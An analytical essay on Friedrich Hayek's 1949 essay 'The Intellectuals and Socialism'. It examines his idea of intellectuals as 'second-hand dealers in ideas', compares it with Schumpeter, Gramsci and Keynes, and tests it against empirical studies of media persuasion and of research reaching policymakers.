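# Hayek's theory of intellectuals as "second-hand dealers in ideas"

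## The 1949 essay and what Hayek meant by an intellectual

"Second-hand dealers in ideas" is Friedrich Hayek's name for people who pass on ideas they did not originate, such as journalists, teachers, clergymen, broadcasters and novelists. Hayek (1899–1992) was an economist from Vienna who worked in Britain through the 1930s and 1940s and won the Nobel Prize in 1974. He used the phrase in *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, a seventeen-page essay in the Spring 1949 issue of the *University of Chicago Law Review*. He claimed that, in the long run, these people decide what a democracy comes to regard as sensible policy. Free-market campaigners later took the essay as practical advice. Edwin Feulner, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, described it as a call to action in his foreword to a reprint, Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom with The Intellectuals and Socialism*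 (2005).

### London, 1931 to 1949

Lionel Robbins, the young professor of economics at the London School of Economics (LSE), invited Hayek to the school. His lectures went so well that in 1931 the LSE gave him a chair, which he still held when the essay appeared. Economists knew him as the main rival of John Maynard Keynes. He became known to the wider public in March 1944 through *The Road to Serfdom*, in which he warned that central economic planning would end in totalitarian rule even where the planners meant well. Wartime paper rationing kept his publisher from meeting demand, and Hayek complained that people knew it as the book nobody could get. *Reader's Digest*, an American monthly, published a condensed version at the front of its April 1945 issue. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of the condensation, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1999).

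Even sales on that scale did little for Hayek's cause in Britain. The Labour Party took office in 1945 intending to carry out many of the policies he had condemned. The British parties then came to agree broadly on full employment, the welfare state and demand management, a settlement historians call the post-war consensus. Demand management was based on Keynes's argument that an economy can stay stuck in mass unemployment when households and firms together spend too little, so a government should spend more or tax less in a slump and do the reverse in a boom. Monetarism, which later challenged this approach, holds that growth of the money supply causes inflation and that governments should control inflation by controlling that growth. In 1949 monetarism was still many years from influencing British politics.

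In April 1947 Hayek gathered several dozen people at a hotel near Lake Geneva, a meeting that led to the Mont Pelerin Society, an international discussion society of market liberals. "Liberal" here, as throughout Hayek's work, has its older meaning of favouring free markets and limited government. Those attending included the economists Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman and the philosopher Karl Popper, but also Henry Hazlitt of *Newsweek* and Leonard Read, who directed an American free-market foundation. Bruce Caldwell, who edited the transcripts, told the Hoover Institution that the participants disagreed a good deal about what the state should do. Friedman liked to tell how Mises stormed out of one session after calling the rest of them a bunch of socialists.

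Historians usually call the revival of market liberalism after the 1930s neoliberalism, though they dispute the name. Ben Jackson argues in *At the Origins of Neo-Liberalism* (2010) that the early theorists saw central planning, not the welfare state, as their chief enemy and accepted substantial regulation and redistribution. This bears on what "socialism" means in Hayek's title. John Blundell, who directed the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), defined the word in the 2005 volume as all ideas devoted to empowering the state. (The IEA is the London free-market think tank that Antony Fisher founded in 1955.) Hayek himself wrote more narrowly of the attraction of "a planned and directed economic system", which is closer to Jackson's account, although he also attacked material equality as a guide to policy.

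### The thesis, and a wrong citation

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, Hayek argued that intellectuals have little power over today's vote but a great deal over the votes of a later generation. He granted that they cannot win over a public that already disagrees with them on a question, but he thought they shape public opinion over time, so that politicians come to act on views intellectuals held years earlier. His evidence was the history of socialism, which he described as a construction of theorists that working people adopted only after long persuasion. He thought socialist parties had always directed their main effort at winning over intellectuals, while conservatives appealed directly to individual voters and usually failed. He ended by asking liberals to offer a Utopia of their own.

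The definition of the second-hand dealer comes from the 1949 essay, though writers often cite *The Road to Serfdom* for it. The confusion probably comes from the 2005 volume in which the IEA printed the *Reader's Digest* condensation of that book and the essay together under a joint title. The volume's copyright page shows that the IEA had reissued the essay separately in 1998 and the condensation in 1999, and that the *University of Chicago Law Review* holds the 1949 copyright on the essay. Hayek wrote the essay five years after *The Road to Serfdom* and four years after Labour's victory, so it is reasonable to read it partly as his explanation of why such a popular book had changed so little.

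### The definition

At the start of part II, Hayek said he was unhappy with the word "intellectual". He noted that even people who use it as a term of abuse withhold it from many who do the work he had in mind. He therefore defined the class by its work, which is to act as an intermediary in spreading ideas. An intellectual in Hayek's sense needs no special knowledge of any subject and need not even be particularly intelligent. He must be able to speak and write easily about many subjects, and have a job or way of life that brings him new ideas before they reach his audience.

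Whether someone meets the condition about timing depends on the audience. A schoolteacher who reads the weekly reviews is a dealer in ideas to the pupils' parents, but gets those ideas from the people who write the reviews. Hayek likewise wrote that outside our own special fields, almost all of us are ordinary men who depend on those whose job is to keep abreast of opinion.

Hayek's list of intellectuals includes journalists, teachers, ministers of religion, lecturers, publicists, radio commentators, writers of fiction, cartoonists and artists. He said that all of them may be masters at conveying ideas, but most are amateurs in the substance of what they convey. In part V he added that most university teachers probably belong with the intellectuals. He thought the class was fairly new in history and still growing, and wondered in passing whether copyright law had artificially enlarged it.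 In a footnote he remarked slyly that nobody was likely to publish a serious inquiry into that question, since people who live by writing control so many of the channels of publication.

Blundell says the label "second-hand dealers in ideas" is not an insult, because most of us pass on ideas borrowed from earlier minds and "second-hand" merely records that fact. He is right about the definition but a little generous about the essay. Hayek did say that intellectuals are mostly honest and guided by good intentions, and that the more goodwill and intelligence the typical intellectual of his day had, the more likely he was to be a socialist. But he also said that their knowledge was often superficial and their intelligence limited. He warned that scholars and businessmen underrated the intellectuals' power because they held them in contempt, but he did not say that the contempt was unfounded.

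### The thinker, the expert and the philosopher

Hayek's class of intellectuals excludes original thinkers, who produce ideas, and experts, who command a particular field. In his view, whether the public hears of the results of thinkers and experts depends mainly on intellectuals, who also make the popular reputations of scientists and scholars. He took an example from his own profession. He claimed that there was probably never a time when most economists recognised by their peers favoured socialism or tariffs, yet intellectuals spread the views of the minority who did. The example clarifies the distinction but does little to establish the claim, because Hayek gave no count of economists and took part in the dispute himself.

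Philosophers are harder to classify because they can also be original thinkers, and Hayek did not say where someone who is both belongs. He called the philosopher "a sort of prince among the intellectuals", which puts the philosopher inside the class and at its head. Philosophers and other intellectuals both look for a consistent view of the world and judge particular opinions by how well they fit it. The philosopher does this more methodically, and his influence is slower and harder to trace but eventually greater, because he affects which opinions all the other intellectuals accept.

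This comparison relies on a criterion that is absent from the opening definition, which identifies intellectuals by their breadth and early access. When Hayek discussed philosophers and scholars who become administrators, he distinguished people by how they judge proposals. An expert weighs a proposal on its specific merits, while an intellectual asks whether it agrees with general ideas then in fashion. Hayek called the stock of such preconceptions in any period the climate of opinion. The two criteria can pick out different people. A careful science reporter, for example, has the breadth and early access but may still judge every claim on its merits.

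### Hard cases

Hayek explicitly counts scientists and doctors as intellectuals when they speak on subjects outside their own fields. They read widely, carry new ideas outside those fields, and get a respectful hearing on most subjects because of what they know about one. The classification depends on what a person is talking about at the time, so a doctor is an intellectual when speaking about economics and an expert when giving a diagnosis.

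Hayek changed the rule for scholars who become university presidents. He wrote that they, like scientists who take charge of a foundation or scholars who become editors, rapidly cease to be scholars at all. The job partly explains this, because a president or foundation head has to assess expert testimony and judge between experts from different fields, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Hayek also wrote, without offering evidence, that these people then judge every issue solely by fashionable general ideas. A foundation head who sends each proposal to specialists and follows their advice is a plausible counterexample.

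In the same passage, Hayek also counts as intellectuals those scholars who actively promote an organisation serving a particular cause. Two years earlier he had founded the Mont Pelerin Society to work out and promote the principles of a free society. By his own definition he was close to being an intellectual himself, though he did not say so.

Hayek thought a scientist could become an intellectual without leaving his own subject. He wrote that a specialist's popular influence begins to rival the philosopher's only when he stops being a specialist and starts to philosophise about the progress of his subject, and usually only after intellectuals have taken him up for reasons that have little to do with his scientific standing. A biologist who reports what natural selection does to finches is an expert, but he becomes an intellectual if he goes on to explain what evolution means for the organisation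 of society, even though he is still talking about evolution. Most real cases fall between these two, and Hayek gave no way to tell where the line is.

Hayek did not discuss think tanks, organisations outside government and universities that produce and promote policy research, but his principles would make some of their staff experts and others intellectuals. An economist who writes a pamphlet for the Institute of Economic Affairs on a market he has studied for years is an expert speaking within his field, regardless of who funds the pamphlet. The editor who commissions pamphlets on a dozen subjects is an intellectual. So is the publicity specialist, because Hayek held that nearly all experts in the technique of conveying knowledge are intellectuals with respect to the knowledge itself. An author who writes a pamphlet on housing one month and on schools the next is also an intellectual.

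Some politicians who write also fit the wording of Hayek's definition. Winston Churchill, for example, could write readily on a very wide range of subjects and heard of most things before his readers did. But Hayek's argument depends on separating intellectuals, who form opinion, from politicians, who respond to it. He told intellectual leaders to leave practical compromises to politicians. If a serving minister counts as an intellectual, then the claim that politics follows the intellectuals includes the claim that politics follows politicians, which is uninformative. It is therefore best to exclude people from the class of intellectuals while they hold office.

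### Schumpeter, Gramsci, and Katz and Lazarsfeld

Joseph Schumpeter, another Austrian-trained economist whose work Hayek cited with approval, supported that last exclusion. His *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) describes intellectuals as people who wield the power of the spoken and written word without direct responsibility for practical affairs. They therefore lack first-hand knowledge of those affairs, and they tend to be critical, since an onlooker makes his mark largely by being a nuisance. Like Hayek, Schumpeter counted doctors and lawyers as intellectuals only when they talk or write outside their professional competence. But he traced the type back to the Greek sophists, and he refused to say that intellectuals talk about everything because they understand nothing, which he wrote would be even more untrue than offensive.

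Hayek and Schumpeter differed most over causes. Schumpeter thought universities produced more graduates than there were suitable posts, and that the disappointed ones drifted into intellectual work, where resentment turned them against capitalism. He also gave intellectuals a smaller part in events than Hayek did. In his account, they supplied theories and slogans to a labour movement they had not created, and made it more radical. Their main role was to voice and organise a hostility to capitalism that came partly from elsewhere. Hayek thought socialism had begun with theorists, and he regarded intellectuals as honestly mistaken. Schumpeter's review of *The Road to Serfdom* called this habit of Hayek's politeness to a fault, and Hayek replied in a footnote to the 1949 essay that it came from profound conviction.

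In 1949, the year of Hayek's essay, a Turin publisher brought out the notes on intellectuals that the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci had written in one of Mussolini's prisons. Gramsci (1949), in *The Intellectuals*, held that everyone is an intellectual in the sense of having a mind and using it, but that only some people have the function of intellectuals in society. Like Hayek, he defined the group by what it does. His range extended beyond Hayek's at both ends, from the creators of science, philosophy and art at the top to humble popularisers of existing knowledge at the bottom, and it also included managers and administrators. He conceded that this stretched the concept considerably.

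Hayek and Gramsci disagreed about how independent intellectuals are. Gramsci called intellectuals the "deputies" of the dominant social group, who help secure the population's consent to that group's leadership. He argued that every major class produces its own "organic" intellectuals, and that the older "traditional" ones, such as clergy and men of letters, only imagine that they stand apart from class. Hayek believed that intellectuals regularly escape their employers' control. He said that capitalist-owned newspapers and universities under reactionary governors had spread socialism because their staff believed in it. The disagreement is factual, and evidence on what owners can get their journalists to print bears directly on it.

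The American sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied a humbler kind of intermediary in *Personal Influence* (1955), their report on Decatur, Illinois. Informal "opinion leaders" there picked up messages from the media, interpreted them and passed them on to people they knew. The idea came from research on the 1940 presidential campaign. Katz (2015) recalled in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* that the leaders were ordinary people who came from every social class and followed the media more closely than those they influenced.

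This resembles Hayek's condition of early access, but opinion leaders come later in the chain. Hayek's dealers mostly write the newspaper, which opinion leaders then read and discuss with their neighbours. If Katz and Lazarsfeld were right, an idea that journalists pass on still needs opinion leaders to pass it on to others. Opinion leaders also may not have the breadth that Hayek required. In Decatur, young women led opinion on fashion and other people led it on politics, and according to Katz, researchers still disagree about whether such leadership is a general trait.

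The sociologists also had methods for finding their subjects. They asked people whether others came to them for advice. They also found people who had changed their minds, asked who had influenced them, and interviewed both parties separately. Hayek had no comparable method. Katz eventually concluded that studying who talks to whom about what is more useful than sorting leaders from followers, because the two often change places.

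### Is the class too wide?

One of Hayek's claims is close to a restatement of his definition of an intellectual. He wrote that the ordinary man learns little about events or ideas except through this class. But the class includes the press, the schools, the pulpit, radio, fiction, most of the universities, and any doctor or scientist who shares opinions in conversation. It is hard to think of anyone else the ordinary man could learn from, so no fact about newspapers or voters could count against the claim.

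The criterion about manner of judging carries a similar risk. Hayek called judging by general ideas perhaps the most characteristic feature of the intellectual. As an observation about journalists and teachers, this can be checked and may be false. But if it is part of the definition, a journalist who judges each proposal on its merits doesn't count as an intellectual, so the generalisation can have no counterexamples. Hayek seems to have moved between the observation and the definition without noticing.

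Defenders can protect the theory in a third way, the one to watch for in historical arguments, by classifying people according to the influence they turned out to have. Hayek wrote that once "the more active part" of the intellectuals has adopted a set of beliefs, general acceptance of those beliefs is almost automatic. If a doctrine wins over a great many lecturers and columnists but spreads no further, a defender can always reply that these were not the active ones. A defender can also reclassify an expert who does reach the public as an intellectual. The claim that intellectuals are influential then becomes circular.

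Several of Hayek's claims are still testable. He held that intermediaries select ideas according to their own convictions, but they might instead follow their owners, advertisers or readers. He held that in any period these convictions lean the same way, but they might cancel each other out. He also held that the intermediaries' opinion changes first and then changes the public's, but a war or a slump might change both at once. None of these claims is true by definition, as long as one decides who the intellectuals are before looking at what happened. Hayek's list of occupations is good enough for that. A researcher could take the people who worked in newspapers, schools and broadcasting in a given year, establish what they believed, and check whether the public came to agree with them, which Hayek did not do for socialism.

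## How ideas are said to pass from intellectuals to policy

Hayek set out his causal argument mostly in parts I and III of the essay, without numbering the steps. It has five premises:

1. People learn of most events and ideas only through intermediaries.
2. Intermediaries have discretion over what they pass on, and owners and employers cannot remove it.
3. They slant what they pass on, and they do so out of honest conviction.
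4. Once the more active intellectuals have adopted a set of beliefs, general acceptance is "almost automatic and irresistible".
5. Policy follows after a delay.

If all five hold, many political contests are decided before the public notices them. Hayek wrote that what looks like a battle of interests has often been settled long before, in "a clash of ideas confined to narrow circles". This conclusion depends least on the third premise, since journalists who slanted the news for money would mislead the public just as well. The premise matters more to anyone who wants to use the theory, because a campaigner cannot bribe an honest opponent and has to change his mind instead.

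Hayek conceded that intellectuals cannot sway votes or decisions on the issues of the moment, so the fact that columnists often back the losing side does not refute his argument. But the concession also makes the argument hard to test. Hayek said only that intellectuals decide the views on which society will act "in the not too distant future", and never how long the delay should be, so a campaign that has achieved nothing after ten years does not yet count against him.

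One passage in part III describes a much quicker route. Hayek observed that even where men of affairs with different views direct policy, intellectuals usually carry it out, and their decisions on detail often determine its net effect. An official who drafts regulations affects policy at once, without any change in public opinion. Hayek did not develop this point, which seems inconsistent with his concession unless he meant the concession to cover only intellectuals who argue in public.

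### The spread of socialism

Hayek's evidence was the history of socialism over the previous hundred years. He claimed that in every country that had moved towards socialism, socialist ideals governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals for many years before those ideals decisively influenced politics. He thought German intellectuals had reached this stage towards the end of the nineteenth century, and English and French intellectuals around the time of the First World War. The United States appeared to him to have reached it after the Second World War.

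These dates imply a delay of about thirty years for Britain. Labour's victory in 1945 came 31 years after 1914 and 27 years after 1918. The end point is open to argument, but 1945 is a better choice than 1924, when Labour first took office, because neither the 1924 government nor the second Labour government of 1929 to 1931 had a majority or carried out a socialist programme. Using 1924 would put the delay at only six to ten years after the intellectuals' supposed conversion.

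If American intellectuals reached the decisive stage between 1945 and 1949, then by the same interval socialism should have come to govern American politics between 1972 and 1980. Instead, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and voters elected Ronald Reagan in 1980. A defender of Hayek could point out that the federal government had grown a great deal in the meantime, with public health insurance for the old in 1965 and wage and price controls in 1971. A better defence is that Hayek expected the trend to continue only as long as socialism attracted the intellectuals, and he hoped to win them back. That is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that, once intellectuals reach this stage, their victory is "merely a question of time".

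Even where the dates fit, the order of events does not show that intellectuals caused the change. Britain fought two wars from 1914 to 1945 in which the state directed much of industry, and it had mass unemployment between them. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30, which added millions of working-class voters. Any of these changes could have helped Labour even without lecturers and journalists. Wartime planning may also have persuaded intellectuals and voters separately that planning worked, in which case intellectuals accepted the idea earlier but did not cause voters to accept it.

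The Labour Party's history gives some support to both Schumpeter and Hayek. Trade unions did much to found the party in 1900, largely because they wanted working men in Parliament, which fits Schumpeter's view that intellectuals joined a labour movement they had not created. But the party adopted its formal commitment to common ownership only in 1918, and Sidney Webb, a prolific writer on social questions who had helped to found the LSE, drafted it. This is a strong example for Hayek of a theorist supplying a programme to a working-class party.

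Hayek's choice of cases is also a problem. He took countries that had moved towards socialism and reported that their intellectuals had turned to it first. To test the theory, he would also have needed countries where the intellectuals converted but politics did not follow, and countries where the state expanded without such a conversion. Germany may be an example of the second kind. Bismarck's government introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, before the date Hayek gave for the German intellectuals' conversion, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Hayek could have replied that sickness insurance is far from a planned economy, and that Bismarck was responding to a movement that theorists had started.

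### Ideas or interests?

George Stigler, a Chicago economist who had attended the first Mont Pelerin meeting, came to reject this kind of history altogether. In essays collected as *The Economist as Preacher* (1982), he argued that economists have very little influence on their societies and mostly supply arguments for what powerful interests already demand. One of his examples was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Popular accounts give much of the credit to free-trade economists and the campaigner Richard Cobden, but Stigler thought England would have moved to free trade in grain without them, because manufacturing was growing and agriculture was shrinking. On this view, both policy and intellectuals' opinions follow changes in interests. Britain's turn to Labour would then reflect the size of its industrial working class and the fact that this class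 could now vote.

Hayek could have answered from his first paragraphs, where he denied that socialism is an obvious remedy that workers will necessarily demand out of self-interest. A miner who wants higher wages and secure work might support stronger unions, tariffs on foreign coal or a nationalised industry. He cannot tell from his interest alone which of these would help, so he needs a theory, and somebody has to provide it. This shows that ideas affect which policy an interest group asks for, but the group's power may still decide whether it gets anything. Stigler's view has a weakness similar to Hayek's, because anyone who infers which interests were powerful from which policies won will never find a counterexample.

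John Maynard Keynes had taken Hayek's side of this dispute in 1936, at the end of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. Clarke's *Serial Evangelists* quotes the closing passage, where Keynes says people greatly overrate vested interests and underrate "the gradual encroachment of ideas". He adds that practical men who think themselves free of intellectual influence are usually the slaves of "some defunct economist".

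Hayek attributed the delay to the time it takes to persuade the public, but Keynes attributed it to the age at which people learn their ideas. He thought that few people take up new theories of economics or politics after the age of 25 or 30, so the ideas that officials and politicians apply are unlikely to be the newest. On that account, a minister of 55 is applying what he learned 25 or 30 years earlier, which is close to the interval that Hayek's dates imply for Britain. The delay is then the time it takes a generation of students to reach high office, and the general public need not be involved.

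In the passage from the *General Theory*, an "academic scribbler" writes something and a madman in authority acts on it a few years later, but Keynes does not say who carried the idea between them. The omission matters in practice. If Keynes was right about how ideas travel, a reformer who can wait thirty years should teach future civil servants, and could largely ignore novelists, clergymen and the popular press. Under both Keynes's and Hayek's theories, the reformer should spend time in the universities.

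Clarke, a historian reviewing a book on free-market think tanks, was sceptical of the passage. He noted that it made a flattering claim about the status of people who produce ideas, and that economists benefited greatly from this claim after the war. He also argued that Keynes's authority rested on the long post-war boom, with its exceptionally high employment, and collapsed when the boom ended. If so, how long people believed the theory depended on events. This is also a problem for Hayek's fourth premise, because acceptance that depends on good results is neither automatic nor irresistible.

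### Experience and the evening news

The obvious objection to the first premise is that people also learn from their own lives. A man who has been out of work for two years knows about unemployment without reading a newspaper, and the British voters of 1945 remembered the 1930s. Hayek's defenders can reply that the unemployed man knows from experience that he has no job, but not why, or what a government could do about it. Whether he blames his employer, the gold standard or a shortage of spending depends on explanations he gets from other people. This reply narrows the premise to a claim about explanations and distant events, which makes it more plausible and no longer close to a restatement of Hayek's definition.

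Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, compared the effects on opinion of reported events and of the people who interpret them. They took 80 policy questions that American pollsters had asked twice in identical words, about three months apart on average. Coders who did not know how opinion had moved read summaries of television news from two months before the first poll until the second. They sorted the relevant items by source, such as the president, an interest group, an expert, a network commentator or an event with no identifiable human actor. They scored each item from +2 if it was clearly in favour of the policy to −2 if it was clearly against. A regression estimated the change in opinion by the second poll associated with each point from each source.

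Commentators had the largest estimated effect. A single mildly favourable comment by an anchor, reporter or commentator was associated with a rise of more than four percentage points in support for the policy. The rise was about three points for a similar item about an expert or a research study, and 0.3 of a point for one about the president. Opinion tended to move slightly away from the positions interest groups took. The estimate for reported events was about half a point, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Page and colleagues concluded that events do not "speak strongly for themselves" and move the public mainly through other people's interpretations.

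That conclusion favours Hayek, but it applies only to events as television reported them. The coders could not count personal experiences such as losing a job or paying more for bread, so the study provides little evidence about them.

The figure for commentators also looks too large. Opinion moved by about five points on average between the two polls, so one remark by an anchorman would account for most of a typical change. Page and colleagues did not believe a single remark had that much effect either. They suspected that commentators were voicing a consensus among the country's elites, or a slant shared by the rest of their network's coverage, and they could not rule out that broadcasters were following their audience. The regression also had to estimate 21 coefficients, plus a constant, from only 80 cases. But the researchers found a similar result when they analysed two sets of 40 cases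 separately, and had found one earlier in their work on columns in the *New York Times*.

If the commentators represented a wider class of educated people who had come to agree with one another, the result is roughly what Hayek would have predicted. But if they were repeating what their viewers already thought, he had the direction of influence wrong.

The result for experts fits Hayek's theory less well, because he believed that the public rarely hears from experts except through intellectuals. Public support for the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union fell by 19% between June and November 1979, while many retired generals and arms specialists were speaking out against it. Hayek could reply that journalists had chosen which specialists to put on the air. Page and colleagues raised the same possibility but had no data to settle it.

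### Who chooses the slant?

Hayek thought that intellectuals escape their employers' control because they know things their employers don't. He even suggested, without naming examples, that employers' attempts to impose orthodoxy had sometimes helped socialism.

Owners can hire people who already agree with them, which is simpler than supervising them. An owner who picks a conservative editor does not need to give him orders. The editor can follow his honest convictions, as Hayek described, and the paper will still publish what the owner wants. The second and third premises could therefore both be true even if owners decided the paper's slant.

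*The Mass Media as Political Actors* notes that American publications take distinctive editorial positions and often keep them for many years. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorials are conservative, for example, while the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* are socially liberal. Staff come and go in that time, so if their convictions alone determined a paper's line, and most of them leaned the same way, the papers should grow more alike. The lasting differences suggest that somebody is selecting the staff. Readers may also be choosing the papers, and editors giving them what they want, which would count against the third premise too.

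The hiring objection has two limits. Owners can hire only from the people available, so an owner who wants free-market writers when most able graduates are socialists will struggle to find them, although some British editors later managed to recruit sympathetic writers. The class Hayek described is also much larger than the press. A newspaper owner can choose his leader writers but has no say over the country's schoolteachers, clergymen or novelists. The objection is therefore strong for newspapers and commercial broadcasting, and weaker for the rest of Hayek's list.

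### How automatic is acceptance?

Many social scientists of the next generation would have thought Hayek's fourth premise plainly wrong. According to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, a 1982 article, their research on persuasion repeatedly found that propaganda reinforces people's preferences and seldom alters them. Page and colleagues blamed the methods for this finding. Researchers who study a single event, such as a presidential debate, look for large and sudden effects, which seldom occur. Surveys find little difference between people who follow the news and people who don't, because almost everyone hears the main stories from somebody.

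Later researchers addressed the problem of cause by randomizing when news articles were published. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to cooperate, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or education. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and chose at random which week the articles would run. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the policy area.

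Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week Americans wrote about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume or 10.4% of a week's. The articles drew more people into the discussion, and the number of different authors rose by 23.9% on the first day. The effect was much the same for Democrats and Republicans. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position of the articles. King and colleagues cautioned that this need not mean anyone had changed their mind, since the articles may have prompted people who already agreed to speak up.

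The effect is large for a handful of small outlets, and it supports Hayek's claim that intermediaries decide what the public discusses. But it had faded to about zero by the sixth day, and the researchers tended to choose quiet weeks, when articles had less competition.

Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested persuasion more directly in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). They gave opinion articles to randomly chosen members of two groups, one drawn from the general public and one from elites. Readers in both groups moved towards the author's position by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and a substantial effect remained a month later. The public moved somewhat more than the elites. The effect on elites is relevant to Hayek's often overlooked claim, in part III of the essay, that outside his own field an expert depends on intellectuals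 almost as much as anyone else does. He described the practical man who denounces socialism as "pernicious rot" in his own trade and repeats socialist opinions about everything else.

An experiment of this kind measures an article's effect on people who read it because a researcher gave it to them. Outside experiments, most people never open the article. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that unfamiliar local and foreign outlets can change opinions about as much as established ones once people have read them, and that the main limit on their influence is that people avoid them. A source's reputation seems to have a limited effect on persuasion. *When Do Sources Persuade?* reports an experiment that raised readers' trust in an invented news outlet for up to ten days. The outlet's opinion pieces then became somewhat more persuasive on more partisan topics but not on a less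 politicised one. Both results suggest that an established intermediary's main advantage is its audience. Hayek would probably have accepted this, since he defined intellectuals by their position and never claimed that they argue especially well.

The most recent experiments found that ordinary news reports have limited influence. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,000 of its readers. Volunteers saw what looked like the site's normal front page. The top story was true for some readers (for instance, that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row) and false for others (that crime had risen). As soon as readers tried to move on, the researchers asked them a few questions and then corrected the false stories.

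Among people who read the true story about crime, 68.5% said afterwards that crime had fallen, against 35.2% of those who read the false one. This 33.3-point difference is very large for a single headline and summary. Yet the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or on whether they would allow facial recognition cameras in public places. Anand and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap.

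On this evidence, an intermediary who slants the facts can change what people believe without changing what they want the government to do, at least in the first few minutes afterwards. Some of the policy questions were only loosely related to the news, which made an effect less likely. Coppock and his co-authors may have found a change in attitudes where Anand and colleagues did not because an opinion article argues for a policy, while a news item about crime figures leaves readers to draw their own conclusion.

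The German experiments also tested a way to reach readers without going through editors. Some readers saw the same true or false crime story as sponsored content, under the name of a website that the researchers had made up. The story still produced a difference of 23.7 points in factual knowledge. Hayek called the convictions of intellectuals the sieve through which all new conceptions must pass before they reach the masses, but a person with money and no reputation can now bypass them by buying space beside the news.

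None of these studies tests premise four as Hayek meant it, because he was thinking of teachers, novelists and journalists repeating the same assumptions for decades, and no experiment can randomise that. Small effects might add up over such a period, or they might fade as fast as they arrive. Page and colleagues found that favourable coverage before the first poll was associated with a slight fall in support by the second, as though people moved back once the coverage had passed. This makes some sense of Hayek's emphasis on convinced intellectuals, because people who believe something go on saying it, but it doesn't support the word "irresistible".

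### Taking research straight to politicians

In part VI of the essay, Hayek granted that a liberal who keeps to practical proposals can influence current policy directly, and he complained only that this success distracts such people from long-run thinking. He did not quite say, as readers sometimes conclude, that talking to politicians is useless until public opinion has changed. Still, politicians in his account do little except follow, and a large experiment in Brazil shows that they can do more.

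In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor explained what the letters should say and reported studies showing that the letters lead more people to pay on time. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls to ask whether they were sending reminders.

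In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said that they were. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same figure as mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. Tax officials whose mayors had attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so the mayors had apparently passed the information on.

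Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, on programmes for young children. On average, the officials gave up lottery chances worth about 36 dollars to learn what a study had found. Most officials changed their estimates of the programmes' effects when they saw the results, and they gave more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

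The mayors' response is evidence that reaching politicians directly can be useful. No newspaper campaign came first, and voters did not have to be persuaded of anything. The process took less than two years, compared with the thirty or so that Hayek's dates imply for British socialism. Mayors who could not stand again were just as likely to attend as those in their first term, so re-election was not the only motive.

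Reminder letters, however, are cheap and simple to send, they raise money for the town, and hardly anyone objects to them. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons and warned that better information might not lead as readily to expensive or politically sensitive policies. They also could not tell whether the research persuaded the mayors or whether a plain recommendation from a trusted organisation would have worked as well.

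Hayek's theory was about harder cases, in which a proposal conflicts with what educated people take for granted. A minister in 1949 who had read an excellent study of the costs of rent control would still have had to face tenants, newspapers and his own party. The Brazilian experiment does not show what he would have done. It does suggest that anyone promoting a policy should first find out whether prevailing opinion opposes it, because if not, a short meeting with the right official may be enough.

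## Why intellectuals favour general principles and visions of the future

In parts IV to VII of the essay, Hayek explained which proposals benefit from intellectuals' habit of judging by general ideas. An intellectual deals with far more subjects than he can study, so a principle that applies to many of them is more useful to him than one that applies to a single subject. Hayek concluded that the power of ideas grows with their "generality, abstractness, and even vagueness".

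Hayek's main example was equality. Someone who believes in it may know nothing about the taxation of land, but he can see which of two proposed taxes would take more from the rich. Hayek thought the people who guide opinion often had a definite conviction only about how a policy would affect equality. They therefore pushed in the same direction on one issue after another, and in his view this changed society even more than believers in equality had intended.

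Hayek's argument is stronger for general ideas than for vague ones, because he had no measure of vagueness and some popular ideas are very detailed. The Beveridge Report of 1942, which shaped Britain's post-war welfare state, was a long technical plan for social insurance, and the public bought hundreds of thousands of copies. It also promised to abolish want, and many readers probably cared more about that simple aim than about the benefit rates. If so, the detail did not hurt the report's popularity because readers were drawn to the aim.

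### Science as a source of error

Hayek thought the typical mistakes of a period often grow out of its real discoveries. When a theory succeeds in one field, intellectuals apply it in others, where it may be false but still has the prestige of science. He listed evolution, relativity and the power of the unconscious among the ideas that intellectuals had used to judge unrelated subjects. When experts in those subjects object, intellectuals may still prefer a crank whose ideas suit the spirit of the time.

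Engineering was the example that worried Hayek most. Engineers successfully design a bridge or a power station as a whole before anyone builds it, and people can easily infer from this success that a government could direct a whole society by a single plan. Hayek admitted that the inference was plausible and that nobody had yet adequately stated the arguments against it. He had tried to do so himself in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), where he argued that no planner could collect the local knowledge that people use when they respond to prices. He thought that until a general argument of this kind prevailed, a manufacturer who knew that planning would fail in his own trade would convince nobody.

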